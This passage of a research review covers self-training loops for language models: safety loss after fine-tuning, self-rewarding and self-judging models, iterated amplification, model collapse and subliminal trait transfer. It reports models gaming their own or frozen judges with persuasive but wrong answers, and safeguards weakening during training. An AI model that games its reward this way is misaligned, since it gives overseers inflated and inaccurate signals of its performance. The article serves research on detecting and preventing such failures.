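After supervised fine-tuning, 28 measures improved, 30 deteriorated and two stayed the same. All three clear shifts under reinforcement learning occurred in one Llama model. Its safeguards became harder to bypass and it endorsed fewer stereotypes, but it made up more facts. Elcock and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning reduced the separation between the models' internal activations for examples with and without several traits, such as power-seeking. These changes correlated with the changes in behaviour.

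Elcock and colleagues' checkpoints are the most useful contrast with Absolute Zero. Under reinforcement learning on human problems, most measures stayed close to their starting values throughout training, whereas the Absolute Zero models became steadily less safe. Self-play could explain the difference, perhaps because the proposer keeps moving the tasks further from anything in the original training. But the starting models also differed, and Elcock and colleagues' reinforcement learning included a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. In their supervised runs on two of the models, the strongest setting of such a penalty cut the average change from 4.68 to 2.29 points, reducing helpful changes as well as harmful ones.

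Chae and colleagues' weight measurements are consistent with some extra effect. Absolute Zero left about 46% of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights unchanged, a smaller share than in comparable models trained by reinforcement learning on existing problems but a larger one than in models trained by supervised fine-tuning. However, the number of changed weights is only a rough guide to changes in behaviour.

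A direct test would train three copies of one safety-trained model with the same verifier, KL penalty and number of updates. One copy would train on human-written problems, another on problems from a frozen proposer and the third on problems from a proposer that learns. If the third copy lost more safety than the other two, that would be evidence that self-play itself has an effect. Until someone runs this comparison, the most cautious interpretation is that narrow training on a task can weaken behaviour the task does not score, and that self-play is one way to do a lot of narrow training without people choosing the data.

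Shao and colleagues reversed some of the loss by briefly training the 7-billion-parameter base model on data from outside the self-play loop, 1,000 pairs of answers from a human-preference dataset about safety. The model's share of safe responses on HarmBench rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, five requests short of the original 64%.

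## Language models that judge their own training

No verifier can grade an essay or medical advice, so training on such answers requires a judge. Human judges are slow and expensive, and since 2022 developers have increasingly given the job to language models, sometimes to the same model being trained.

### From a written constitution to self-reward

Anthropic's constitutional AI (2022) used a model's feedback in two phases. In the first, a model answered prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, criticised its answers against a written list of principles, rewrote them and was trained on the rewritten versions. The critiques were sometimes inaccurate, and large models did about as well when they rewrote answers without critiquing them first. In the second phase, a model chose the better of two answers according to the principles. A separate preference model was trained on these choices, and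 its scores were the reward for reinforcement learning. People still wrote the principles and compared answers for helpfulness, and the preference model stayed fixed while the policy learned from it.

Self-rewarding language models, which Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, removed this separation. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The same model grades them.
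3. Training raises the probability of the highest-graded answer relative to the lowest-graded one.
4. The updated model writes and grades the answers in the next round.

In step 4, an update meant to improve the answers also changes the grading that provides the training signal, because the same weights produce both the answers and the grades. In the earlier notation, $F_{t+1}$ can differ from $F_t$ even if no one decided to change it.

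Meta-rewarding, another 2024 method, tried to improve the grading directly. The model also acts as a meta-judge, comparing its own judgements, and trains on those comparisons. According to the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), this brought the model's judgements closer to those of GPT-4 and of people than self-rewarding did, but the gains slowed in later rounds. Self-judging is now also used in large commercial models. Agnihotri and Kapoor note in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) that DeepSeek-V4's policy serves as its own reward model, guided by written grading criteria.

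### How a small bias builds up

Suppose a judge grades answers out of 10 and gives confidently worded ones 0.1 points too many. Let $b_t$ be this bias in generation $t$'s judge. If each new judge trains on its predecessor's verdicts, a simple model of the bias is

$$b_{t+1} = m(1-g)\,b_t + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the bias that each round of training adds, $g$ is the share of verdicts that come from a correct outside source, and $m$ is how strongly the new judge reproduces the bias in its training data. The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $m = 1$, which means the new judge copies that bias unchanged.

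| Judge | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Generation 50 | Eventual bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Retrained, no correct verdicts | 0.10 | 1.00 | 5.00 | No limit |
| Retrained, 1% correct verdicts | 0.10 | 0.96 | 3.95 | 10 |
| Retrained, 10% correct verdicts | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 1 |

With no correct verdicts, the bias is $t\varepsilon$. With some, it levels off at $\varepsilon/g$.

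The bias grows faster if training exaggerates it. This could happen when a verdict records only which of two answers won, because a slight preference then looks like a definite one. With $m = 1.1$ and no correct verdicts, the bias is 1.6 points by generation 10 and exceeds the ten-point scale by generation 26. Having 10% of verdicts correct would only just stop the bias from growing without limit, and 1% would be too few.

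The example assumes that every round's new error points in the same direction. Errors in random directions would partly cancel, leaving a typical bias of about 0.7 points after 50 generations instead of 5. But some errors seem to have a consistent direction. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that models favour their own outputs and that self-rewarding training amplifies this preference. It also cites an experiment in which political bias grew over repeated self-training.

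Freezing the judge stops the bias from growing. If a frozen judge never underrates an answer and never overrates one by more than 0.1 points, a policy that maximises the judge's score loses at most 0.1 points of real quality, because any worse answer would score below the best one. However, a real judge may be badly wrong about unusual answers, and training pushes the policy towards whatever the judge overrates most.

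### Reward that rises while accuracy falls

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tested self-judging on school mathematics, where the real accuracy could be checked. A 4-billion-parameter model solved a problem and then read its solution along with the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did in a run rewarded using the true answers.

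When the researchers kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, the reward continued to rise while accuracy fell sharply. The model began to write formulaic solutions, in which it repeated the final answer or insisted that it was "the only logical conclusion". It had learned to write text that made "Yes" likely whether or not the answer was right.

Changes in the judge during training were not the main cause of the late collapse. In a shorter comparison, a frozen copy of the original model gave nearly the same results as the live judge, and accuracy also peaked and then declined under two frozen judges from other model families. Averaging the live judge with three frozen ones made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

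Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar failure without the initial improvement. Zhou had a model answer mathematics questions with little room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy low, and trained it to prefer answers it had accepted as correct. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Rewarding exact matches with the true answers instead produced no such inflation and raised accuracy slightly.

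If $A$ is the policy's accuracy, $\mathrm{FPR}$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $\mathrm{FNR}$ the share of right answers it rejects, then

$$\text{acceptance rate} - A = (1-A)\,\mathrm{FPR} - A\,\mathrm{FNR}$$

The gap can't exceed $1-A$, where $A$ is accuracy, because only wrong answers can be wrongly accepted. At 20% accuracy, the gap can reach 80 points. When Zhou let the model reason and its accuracy was about 84%, the gap was only 9 points. A policy near the limit of its ability is therefore the most exposed to wrongly accepted answers, and it may become exposed again when developers give it harder tasks.

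Other judges also accepted more of the wrong answers after this training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself (Qwen3, 4B) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen 4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

A frozen copy of the original judge also accepted more of the answers, so they had become more convincing even by an unchanged standard. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, acceptance rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs, but the other two showed no inflation.

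### Small amounts of ground truth

Rentschler and Roberts then gave the judge the correct answer for a fraction of the training prompts. Accuracy stayed stable through the extended training when that fraction was 10%, and declined only slightly when it was 1%. The policy's input did not indicate which prompts these were, so the policy could not limit its empty persuasion to the others.

The logarithmic reward may help explain why a small share of true answers was enough. Suppose an empty but persuasive solution raises the probability of "Yes" from 95% to 99% when the judge cannot see the true answer, which adds about 0.04 to the reward. If the judge can see that the solution is wrong and the probability drops to 0.1%, the reward falls by nearly 7. Even if this happens on only one prompt in a hundred, it lowers the average reward by about 0.07, more than the persuasion adds. A reward with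 a narrower range might need a larger share of true answers.

A judge can sometimes catch wrong answers by working out its own answer first. When Zhou told the judge to recompute each answer before deciding, it accepted 72% of the wrong ones. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1%, although it could see the policy's answer throughout. In a stricter version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, then accepted that answer only if it matched its own. When this version supplied the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

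Having the judge commit to its own solution first works only if it can solve the problem. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems when allowed to reason, far more than the policy it graded. On programming tasks, doing so made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out most essays and advice.

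An anchor can be wrong. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), an automated system repeatedly rewrote a model's instructions for reviewing contracts and kept the versions that scored best. When an error in the data pipeline flipped a human reviewer's label, the system deleted correct compliance rules to match the wrong label. For a separate code-quality test, engineers scored 15 software directories and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39, so most of the "ground truth" came from another model judge. These loops changed prompts, not weights, but a training run would face the same problem if its few trusted answers included errors.

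### Why noise does less harm than bias

Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, derives a condition under which a small training step improves real performance on average:

$$\rho > \frac{\eta L}{2}\left(\rho^2 + \frac{1}{\mathrm{SNR}_G} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{SNR}_V}\right)$$

The alignment coefficient $\rho$ measures how well the judge's score tracks real performance, $\eta$ is the step size, and $L$ limits how sharply performance can curve. $\mathrm{SNR}_G$ and $\mathrm{SNR}_V$ are the signal-to-noise ratios of the generated answers and of the judge's verdicts.

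If $\rho = 0.5$, $\eta L = 0.1$ and the ratio is 0.2 for both kinds of noise, the right side is 0.51 and the condition narrowly fails. Removing the judge's noise or halving the step would lower the right side to 0.26. For any positive $\rho$, a small enough step meets the condition, so noise can slow learning without reversing it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it does not prove that performance will fall.

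Experiments support the point about noise. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which randomly flipping up to 20% of coding test results lowered a model's score by only about one point. At a 20% flip rate, a right answer earns a reward 80% of the time and a wrong one 20%, so training still favors right answers.

Self-judging tends to produce systematic bias, which Chojecki's proof assumes is negligible. A judge that always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer pushes every update in the same direction, however small the steps are. Shared bias also limits the benefit of using several judges. Chojecki proves that averaging $M$ judges divides the noise in their verdicts by $M$ if their errors are independent and average zero, but in Zhou's tests the judges' errors were correlated. Training against a panel of three judges that had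 to agree unanimously raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%, and a larger judge outside the panel also accepted more of the wrong answers.

Chojecki proposes a formula for how alignment might decay over training, $\dot\rho \approx -\gamma\lVert\dot\theta\rVert$, in which $\rho$ falls at a rate proportional to how fast the weights $\theta$ change. If that were true, every sufficiently long run would stop improving unless developers renewed the judge, for example with new human data. However, Chojecki calls the formula heuristic and does not measure $\gamma$. The value of $\gamma$ must depend on the judge, because it would be zero for a chess program scored by the rules of the game. The late collapse in self-judged mathematics fits the formula, but it would also fit many others.

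### A guarantee about confidence

The most favourable theoretical result is in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It studies a simplified version in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. After $T$ rounds with $n$ samples each, the share of prompts on which the model gives its own favourite answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most about

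$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{cn}} + r^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{cn}}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $\kappa_0$ is large if the first model spreads its probability thinly over many answers. Its influence shrinks exponentially, because $r$ is less than 1 and multiplies it again in each further round. The theorem assumes that the favourite answer always has a probability of at least $c$ and leads its nearest rival by a margin $\gamma$. It also assumes that the class of models being trained contains the ideal solution.

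The guarantee concerns the model's confidence in its favourite answer, whether or not that answer is right, although Fu and colleagues present it as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. An exact update raises each probability to a power greater than one and rescales the results. If the power is 2 and the model starts with 60% on a wrong answer and 40% on the right one, the wrong answer rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. The model meets the theorem's conditions on confidence and margin throughout. If the favourite had been right, the same three rounds would have raised accuracy from 60% to 96%. Self-rewarding of this kind therefore helps where the model's first choice is usually correct, and otherwise entrenches its errors.

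### Judges that were good enough

In practice, judges need not be perfect. Plesner and colleagues trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using a range of judges that marked answers against written criteria. Three frontier models then graded the results. Training with one judge, Gemma 4 26B, produced 95% of the improvement achieved with the best judge in each test, at about 1% of the frontier models' grading cost. Judges that agreed more closely with the frontier models were not reliably better for training.

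In one exception, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored lower after training on verdicts from the same Qwen3 model than it had before training, even though that judge agreed fairly well with the frontier models. The runs lasted about 100 steps, and the researchers did not specifically test whether policies had learned to exploit their judges. Language models also assigned the final grades, and they may share some of the training judges' biases.

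Agnihotri and Kapoor could compare their judge's ratings with true answers. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled solutions, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers it rated 80% likely to be correct were correct, and then froze it. A small model trained on the judge's verdicts improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on competition mathematics. Training with the answer key reached 76.9%, while training with random rewards improved the score by less than one point. As the small model's answers changed during training, the judge's average calibration error on them was 7.4 percentage points, about half that of an ordinary judge built on the same underlying model. The researchers saw no sign that the small model was exploiting the judge.

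This is good evidence that a frozen judge can stay accurate while the policy changes, but the conditions were favourable. The judge had 26 billion parameters and the policy 1.7 billion, training lasted 100 steps, and the researchers' own company had built the judge. On problems that the policy mostly failed, where Zhou's formula leaves the most room for error, the judge gave answers a 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were correct.

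### When a frozen judge falls behind

A frozen judge can also become less useful as the models it grades improve. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that judges trained on older models' answers were less accurate at grading answers from newer, stronger models. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a related problem, in which an unchanged judge agrees less with people because the cases it sees have changed. The training signal has not drifted, since the judge would still give the old answers the same scores.

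*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge alongside a model that writes tasks and a model that solves them. The judge learned from answers ranked by how they were produced, not by its own verdicts. The solver's answers ranked above the task-writer's, because only the solver trains to answer well, and answers assembled from solved subtasks ranked above the solver's single attempts.

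With a frozen judge, the solver improved for about three rounds and then levelled off. With the co-trained judge, it improved through all ten rounds. It reached 20.8 on open-ended tasks, compared with 16.4 under the frozen judge, and 54.4 on tasks with checkable results, compared with 52.7. The second kind of ranking was poor at first. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the assembled answer in 21% of comparisons in round one, more than half from round four, and 70% to 80% in later rounds.

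These rankings do not inherit the old judge's bias, so the term $m(1-g)b_t$ in the simple model above largely disappears. They could still contain a constant bias of their own. For instance, if assembled answers tend to be longer, the judge may learn to reward length. The judge also began as an existing reward model, so the loop started from human preferences even though it added no new ones.

### What separates sharpening from drift

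Freezing the judge prevents drift in the signal, but policies have exploited frozen judges, and J-Zero improved for longer when its judge was updated during training. The source of the judge's training data therefore matters more than whether its weights change. A judge trained on its own verdicts cannot correct a consistent error. It has at least some chance of doing so if it is trained on true answers or on rankings that do not depend on its verdicts.

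The evidence is strongest for adding true answers, because doing so changed the outcome in an otherwise identical training run. That experiment used one small model and school mathematics, where a true answer is unambiguous. A developer training a model to be honest or kind would have to rely on disputed human judgements, and no comparable experiment shows whether a 1% share of these would be enough.

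The successes with calibrated, inexpensive and co-trained judges offer limited reassurance because they come from only about 100 to 150 policy updates. The self-judged mathematics run also looked as good as training on the answer key until the researchers continued it well past its peak.

None of these experiments measured how fast bias compounds when each judge learns from the last one's verdicts. Measuring this would require saving every judge over dozens of generations and having them all grade a fixed set of answers that people had also graded. A developer could then estimate $m$ and $\varepsilon$ from the growth in the judges' shared errors and use them to calculate how much ground truth the lineage needs.

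## What repeated distillation loses

In repeated distillation, each student generates the training examples for the next. Whatever a student fails to learn is missing from those examples, so a lineage that only copies itself tends to lose information. A lineage can still improve if something makes each student better before it becomes the next teacher.

### Search as a better teacher

AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero search before each move, and their networks learn to match the search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* calls the search a "policy improvement operator" because it turns the network's move probabilities into stronger ones.

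The finished AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. A gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about 75% of games. Without search, the network was slightly weaker than the first AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion in 2015. Even after 40 days of training, the network had learned only part of what the search could find. This shortfall did not compound over generations, because the program ran a new search before every move and training corrected its predictions using the results of the games.

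### Iterated distillation and amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, apply the same pattern to tasks that have no rulebook to score them, such as judging the design of a transit system. A person takes the place of the search:

1. The person splits a question into subquestions, such as what the system would cost and whom it would serve.
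2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines the answers into a final one.
4. The model trains to give that final answer directly.

At first the model answers at random, so it learns only what the person can do alone. Once it can answer simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and the model then learns to answer those. If all goes well, the final model approximates a huge team of copies of the person.

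The argument that this preserves alignment works by induction. If the person has good aims and the current model helps faithfully, the two together should produce answers that serve those aims. The next model imitates the answers and so should inherit the aims. The argument has three premises:

- A person with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone.
- Splitting up a question does not lose sight of what the person wanted from the answer.
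- Imitation passes on the aims along with the skill, even for questions unlike those in training.

Christiano and colleagues defend the premise about teamwork by pointing out that organisations often outperform individuals, and that even a 10% advantage would give the model something to learn from. They hope the model will pick up the person's values as it becomes competent, because combining the answers involves value judgements. But their training loop, unlike AlphaZero's, has no game result to show when a generation has gone wrong.

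Their experiments used five algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one task, the model saw a rule for rearranging up to 64 items and had to work out where an item would end up after many applications of the rule. The program split twelve applications into two sets of six. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as it did from the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed the program's help between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, while learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

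This is good evidence that the loop can learn without an outside reward, but little evidence about alignment, because the program always split questions correctly and the answers involved no value judgements.

### Do the errors accumulate?

A common objection is that each round of imitation adds errors, which later rounds build on. Christiano and colleagues' measurements show how this could happen. The model was always less accurate than the system it imitated. That system needed several correct answers from the model at once, so it was slightly less accurate on questions at each level than the model was on questions one level shallower.

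Suppose imitation introduces errors into a fraction $\varepsilon$ of answers at each level, each answer depends on two answers from the level below, and any error makes the final answer wrong. Accuracy at level $d$ is then $(1-\varepsilon)^{2^d-1}$. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, accuracy is 73% at level 5 and almost zero at level 10. With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, it is 97% at level 5 and 36% at level 10.

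The loop has some ways to counter this. It trains on easy and hard questions together, so errors on the easy ones can keep shrinking. The person can also put the same question to several copies of the model and take the majority answer. If three copies each err on 1% of questions, independently, their majority errs on 0.03%. When the task was to find the shortest path through a network, the hand-written program compared rival suggestions for the next step and checked that each was possible. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) adds another safeguard, in which the person, helped by copies of the model, inspects the model whenever the target of imitation changes.

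These safeguards work best against mistakes that vary from copy to copy. But copies of the same model are likely to share many errors, and a small shift in the model's values would probably be one of them.

### Losing variety by chance

Plain copying has no search or human help to improve the teacher. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, models this copying with the Wright–Fisher process, which population geneticists use to describe how small populations lose rare gene variants. A parent model assigns a probability to each of many items, such as facts or ways of answering. The child is trained on $n$ samples from the parent and assigns each item a probability equal to its frequency in those samples.

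Variety, $H = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, is the chance that two samples from a model differ, where $p_i$ is the probability of item $i$. Two samples from the child go back to the same training example with probability $1/n$, and then they must match. Otherwise they go back to two separate draws from the parent, which differ with probability $H$. On average, therefore,

$$\mathbb{E}[H_t] = H_0\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t$$

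With $n = 100$, each generation loses 1% of the remaining variety, and half is gone after about 69 generations. With $n = 10{,}000$, losing half takes about 6,900 generations.

Rare items are most at risk. An item with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 samples, and once it is absent it can't come back. *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes* (2025) derives a formula for the time until a distribution first loses an item.

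This random loss favours no item, so each item's average share across many lineages stays the same. The chance that an item eventually replaces all the others equals its starting share. If a model answers a question honestly 90% of the time and evasively 10% of the time, about one lineage in ten will end up giving only evasive answers, even though nothing in training favours them.

### When a filter sets the direction

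A filter or a biased judge also changes the average, and its effect compounds over generations, as in Pope's example of biased text cleaning. If answers A and B start out equally common and a filter keeps A 5% more often than B, A makes up 97% of answers after 69 generations. Larger samples slow the random loss but don't reduce the filter's effect.

In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) separated the two effects with a simple model that predicts each word from the previous two. Each lineage started with 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and ran for twelve generations. Le counted how many of the rarer words survived in the training text and measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well.

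| Training text for each generation | Rare words kept | Perplexity on human text, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Model output only | 20% | 7.7 |
| Random half of the output | 20% | 7.7 |
| Output that a reference model rates as likely | 2% | 11.2 |
| Output chosen to favour rare words | 56% | 12.3 |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% | 2.8 |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% | 1.3 |
| All past training text | 100% | 1.3 |

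Le found that 20% of rare words survived in the unfiltered lineage, exactly the share predicted by random sampling alone, calculated from word frequencies with no fitted parameters. A random filter changed nothing. A filter for likely text removed nearly all the rare words, but another likelihood filter, based on the model's own ratings, kept 24%. Favouring rare words kept more of them but made the model worse at predicting human text, so a lineage can keep its variety and still move away from its source.

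Directional change can also occur without an explicit filter. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that training a Llama model on accumulated synthetic data strengthened the mathematical skills it was already good at and weakened others. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that systematic truncation error alone is enough to make diffusion image generators drift progressively from the original data.

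### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call the degradation of successive models trained on earlier models' output *model collapse*. The models first lose rare content. Later, their output often has much less variety and may barely resemble the original data. They trace this to finite samples, models that can't represent the data exactly, and imperfect learning procedures. They prove that if each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous generation's curve, the width shrinks to zero while the expected distance from the original data grows without limit.

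They then fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles. The fine-tuned model generated a continuation of each block of the original text, and these continuations became the next generation's training data. Later generations predicted real articles less well. They generated more text that the first model would have given a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have generated. By the fifth generation, the continuation of a passage about church towers mentioned translation into more than 100 languages.

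When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. These runs used ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference. The models also wrote their continuations with beam search, which favors highly probable text, so the data was pushed toward such text in addition to the random loss.

Le repeated the experiment with ordinary random sampling and no human text in the prompts. Over ten generations, perplexity rose from 47 to 102, but the lineage kept 59% of its rare words, compared with the 33% expected from random loss. Le suggests that rare words kept returning because every generation started again from the pretrained weights.

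### Keeping the original data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that these experiments are unrealistic because each generation's data mostly or entirely replace the previous generation's, whereas new text on the internet is added to the old. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. The models got worse with each generation when synthetic stories replaced the old data, but later models did as well as the first or better when synthetic stories were added to all the earlier data.

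For a simple linear model, they compare the two cases exactly. If $C$ is the error of the first generation, the error after $n$ generations is

$$\text{replace: } C\,n \qquad\qquad \text{accumulate: } C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,C$$

After 100 generations, the error is $100C$ if new data replaces the old and about $1.63C$ if the data accumulates. Generation $i$ adds only $1/i$ of the accumulated data, so noise from later generations has less effect. The larger dataset alone does not explain the benefit, because language models trained on equally large, purely synthetic datasets still got worse, though more slowly.

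In a test with generated faces, error still rose slowly under accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared. The "real" stories also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiments show the value of keeping a fixed starting dataset, not of human data in particular. Accumulation also requires more training with each generation. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) cites earlier work in which performance slowly declined when each generation trained on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data.

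Some researchers set a stricter standard than bounded error. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. A lineage can therefore avoid runaway decline and still perform worse than it would have with only real data.

### How much real data is enough?

Gilestro calculates where variety settles if each generation trains on $m$ new real samples along with $n$ samples from its parent:

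$$\frac{H_{\text{eq}}}{H^*} = \frac{m(2n+m-1)}{n+2nm+m^2} \;\approx\; \frac{2m}{2m+1} \quad\text{when } m \ll n$$

$H^*$ is the variety of the real data. When real samples are a small minority, $n$ drops out of the formula, so the result depends on how many real samples there are rather than on their share.

| Real samples | Samples from the parent | Real share | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.5% | 67% |
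| 10 | 200 | 4.8% | 95% |
| 10 | 20,000 | 0.05% | 95% |

A larger sample from the parent dilutes the real data but slows the random loss in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel.

Average variety is a poor guide to whether any particular rare item survives. An item that makes up one in 10,000 real samples has only a 63% chance of appearing in a batch of 10,000. The real data also have to cover the right topic. When Gilestro used a fixed number of real samples on one topic, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7% when the same number was spread over ten topics. In another simulation, a lineage that began using its own collapsed output as the reference never recovered what it had lost.

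Real neural networks copy imperfectly. Gilestro found that networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen and collapsed more slowly than the formula predicts. An image generator favoured common items and collapsed faster, going from thirty kinds of handwritten digit to one in fifteen generations. When about 10% of the data was real, all thirty kinds survived. Real data helped every network tested, but the evidence for the exact counting rule comes mainly from the simplified model.

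*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that stability depends on a high enough ratio of real to synthetic data. Gilestro notes that for minimising squared error, the best share of real data can be about 60%, because that goal counts every sample equally rather than measuring which items survive.

The share of real data also matters when a filter pushes in one direction. With the filter that keeps A 5% more often than B, and real data split equally between the two, A still settles at about 99.5% of answers when ten of 20,000 samples are real. It settles at 69% if real data make up 5% of the training set, and at 51% if they make up half. A few real samples can therefore protect a lineage well against chance, but they hardly protect it at all against a biased filter.

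Real data can also go out of date. Le trained lineages on 2,000 invented facts, some of which changed between generations. The faster the facts changed, the less accurate the models were and the more often they gave outdated answers. Models that inherited their predecessor's weights kept more knowledge when the facts stayed the same but carried over more outdated answers when the facts changed. An archive only covers the world up to the time its data were collected, so a lineage needs new data to keep up with later changes.

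### Chains that converge on a prior

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) draws on *iterated learning*, the study of how languages change as each generation learns from the last. In 2007, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved that a chain of Bayesian learners converges on the learners' *prior*, the beliefs they hold before seeing any data.

Suppose a language can form plurals by rule A or rule B, and every learner starts out 80% confident in A. Speakers follow their own rule 90% of the time, and each learner hears one example. The learner updates the two probabilities and then picks a rule at random according to them. If the original speaker uses B, the first learner has a 37% chance of picking A. This rises to 57% for the second learner, 68% for the third and 80% by the tenth, when the original speaker's rule no longer has any noticeable influence. With more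 examples per learner, the chance would rise more slowly but still end at 80%.

The proof assumes that all learners share a prior, learn only from their predecessor and choose beliefs in proportion to their probability. The last assumption makes a large difference. If learners always chose the more probable rule, half of the generations in this example would end up choosing A and half B. If such learners started with 95% confidence in A, they would all choose A.

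The theorem implies that, in a lineage of models, an objective conveyed only by the first generation's data could disappear completely. Later models would then reflect the biases of the learning system. If every generation starts from the same pretrained model, that model's tendencies act as the prior, so whether the outcome is good or bad depends on those tendencies.

Guo and colleagues tested these ideas on two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. In each of ten generations, they fine-tuned the original model on up to 50,000 passages written by the previous generation's model. In LLaMA-2's English text, irregular verb forms declined by 43%. By the third generation, regular forms had replaced rare irregular ones such as "wrung", but common ones such as "went" mostly remained.

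LLaMA-2's score for consistently using similar sentence structures for similar meanings rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. In a lineage that started with artificially regular text, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. Filtering passages at random made almost no difference, but the score ended at 0.48 when a larger model kept the 70% of passages that did best on tests of comprehension, consistency and summarisation.

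The similar end points fit the theory that the starting data stop mattering. However, both scores were still falling, so the lineages may not have converged. The models also generated text with settings that cut off unlikely words, which could explain some of the regularisation. Guo and colleagues present the theory as a structural analogy, since no one has shown when fine-tuning behaves like Bayesian learning.

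*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that some simple networks that learn from one another's output can converge on a stable, well-structured dataset rather than a degraded one. Its theory does not yet cover the nonlinear networks used in practice.

### Distortion without retraining

Repeated copying can distort information even if the model never changes. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had language models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. In the original version of one news report, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell from the lorry and wrote off a £50,000 car. When the other language was Thai, the tenth version said that a bus was fined $50,000. In the hundredth, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it.

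On news articles, factual accuracy fell four to five times as fast through Thai as through French. Mixing two models gave slightly worse results than either model alone for French, and results between the two models' for Thai. Lower randomness and stricter instructions reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

No weights changed in this experiment, so it shows how information degrades, not how a model's objective drifts. Anyone with the original article could start again with an equally capable model. Developers who train a model lineage on the hundredth version can't do this unless they have kept the original.

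## Traits that pass from teacher to student

Repeated copying loses rare content, but a student can also acquire traits that appear nowhere in the text it copies. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) showed that a language model can pick up its teacher's favourite animal by training only on numbers its teacher generated. Later work on Google's Gemini models found traits that also survive filtering, apparently for a different reason.

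### Owls in number sequences

Cloud and colleagues' experiment has five steps:

1. Give a copy of a language model a trait, either by fine-tuning it or with a standing instruction.
2. Have this teacher continue sequences of numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in a strict format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers.
5. Ask this student about its favourite animal.

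*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), which reuses Cloud and colleagues' code, gives an example instruction that begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." A control student trains the same way on numbers from a model without the instruction.

The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite.

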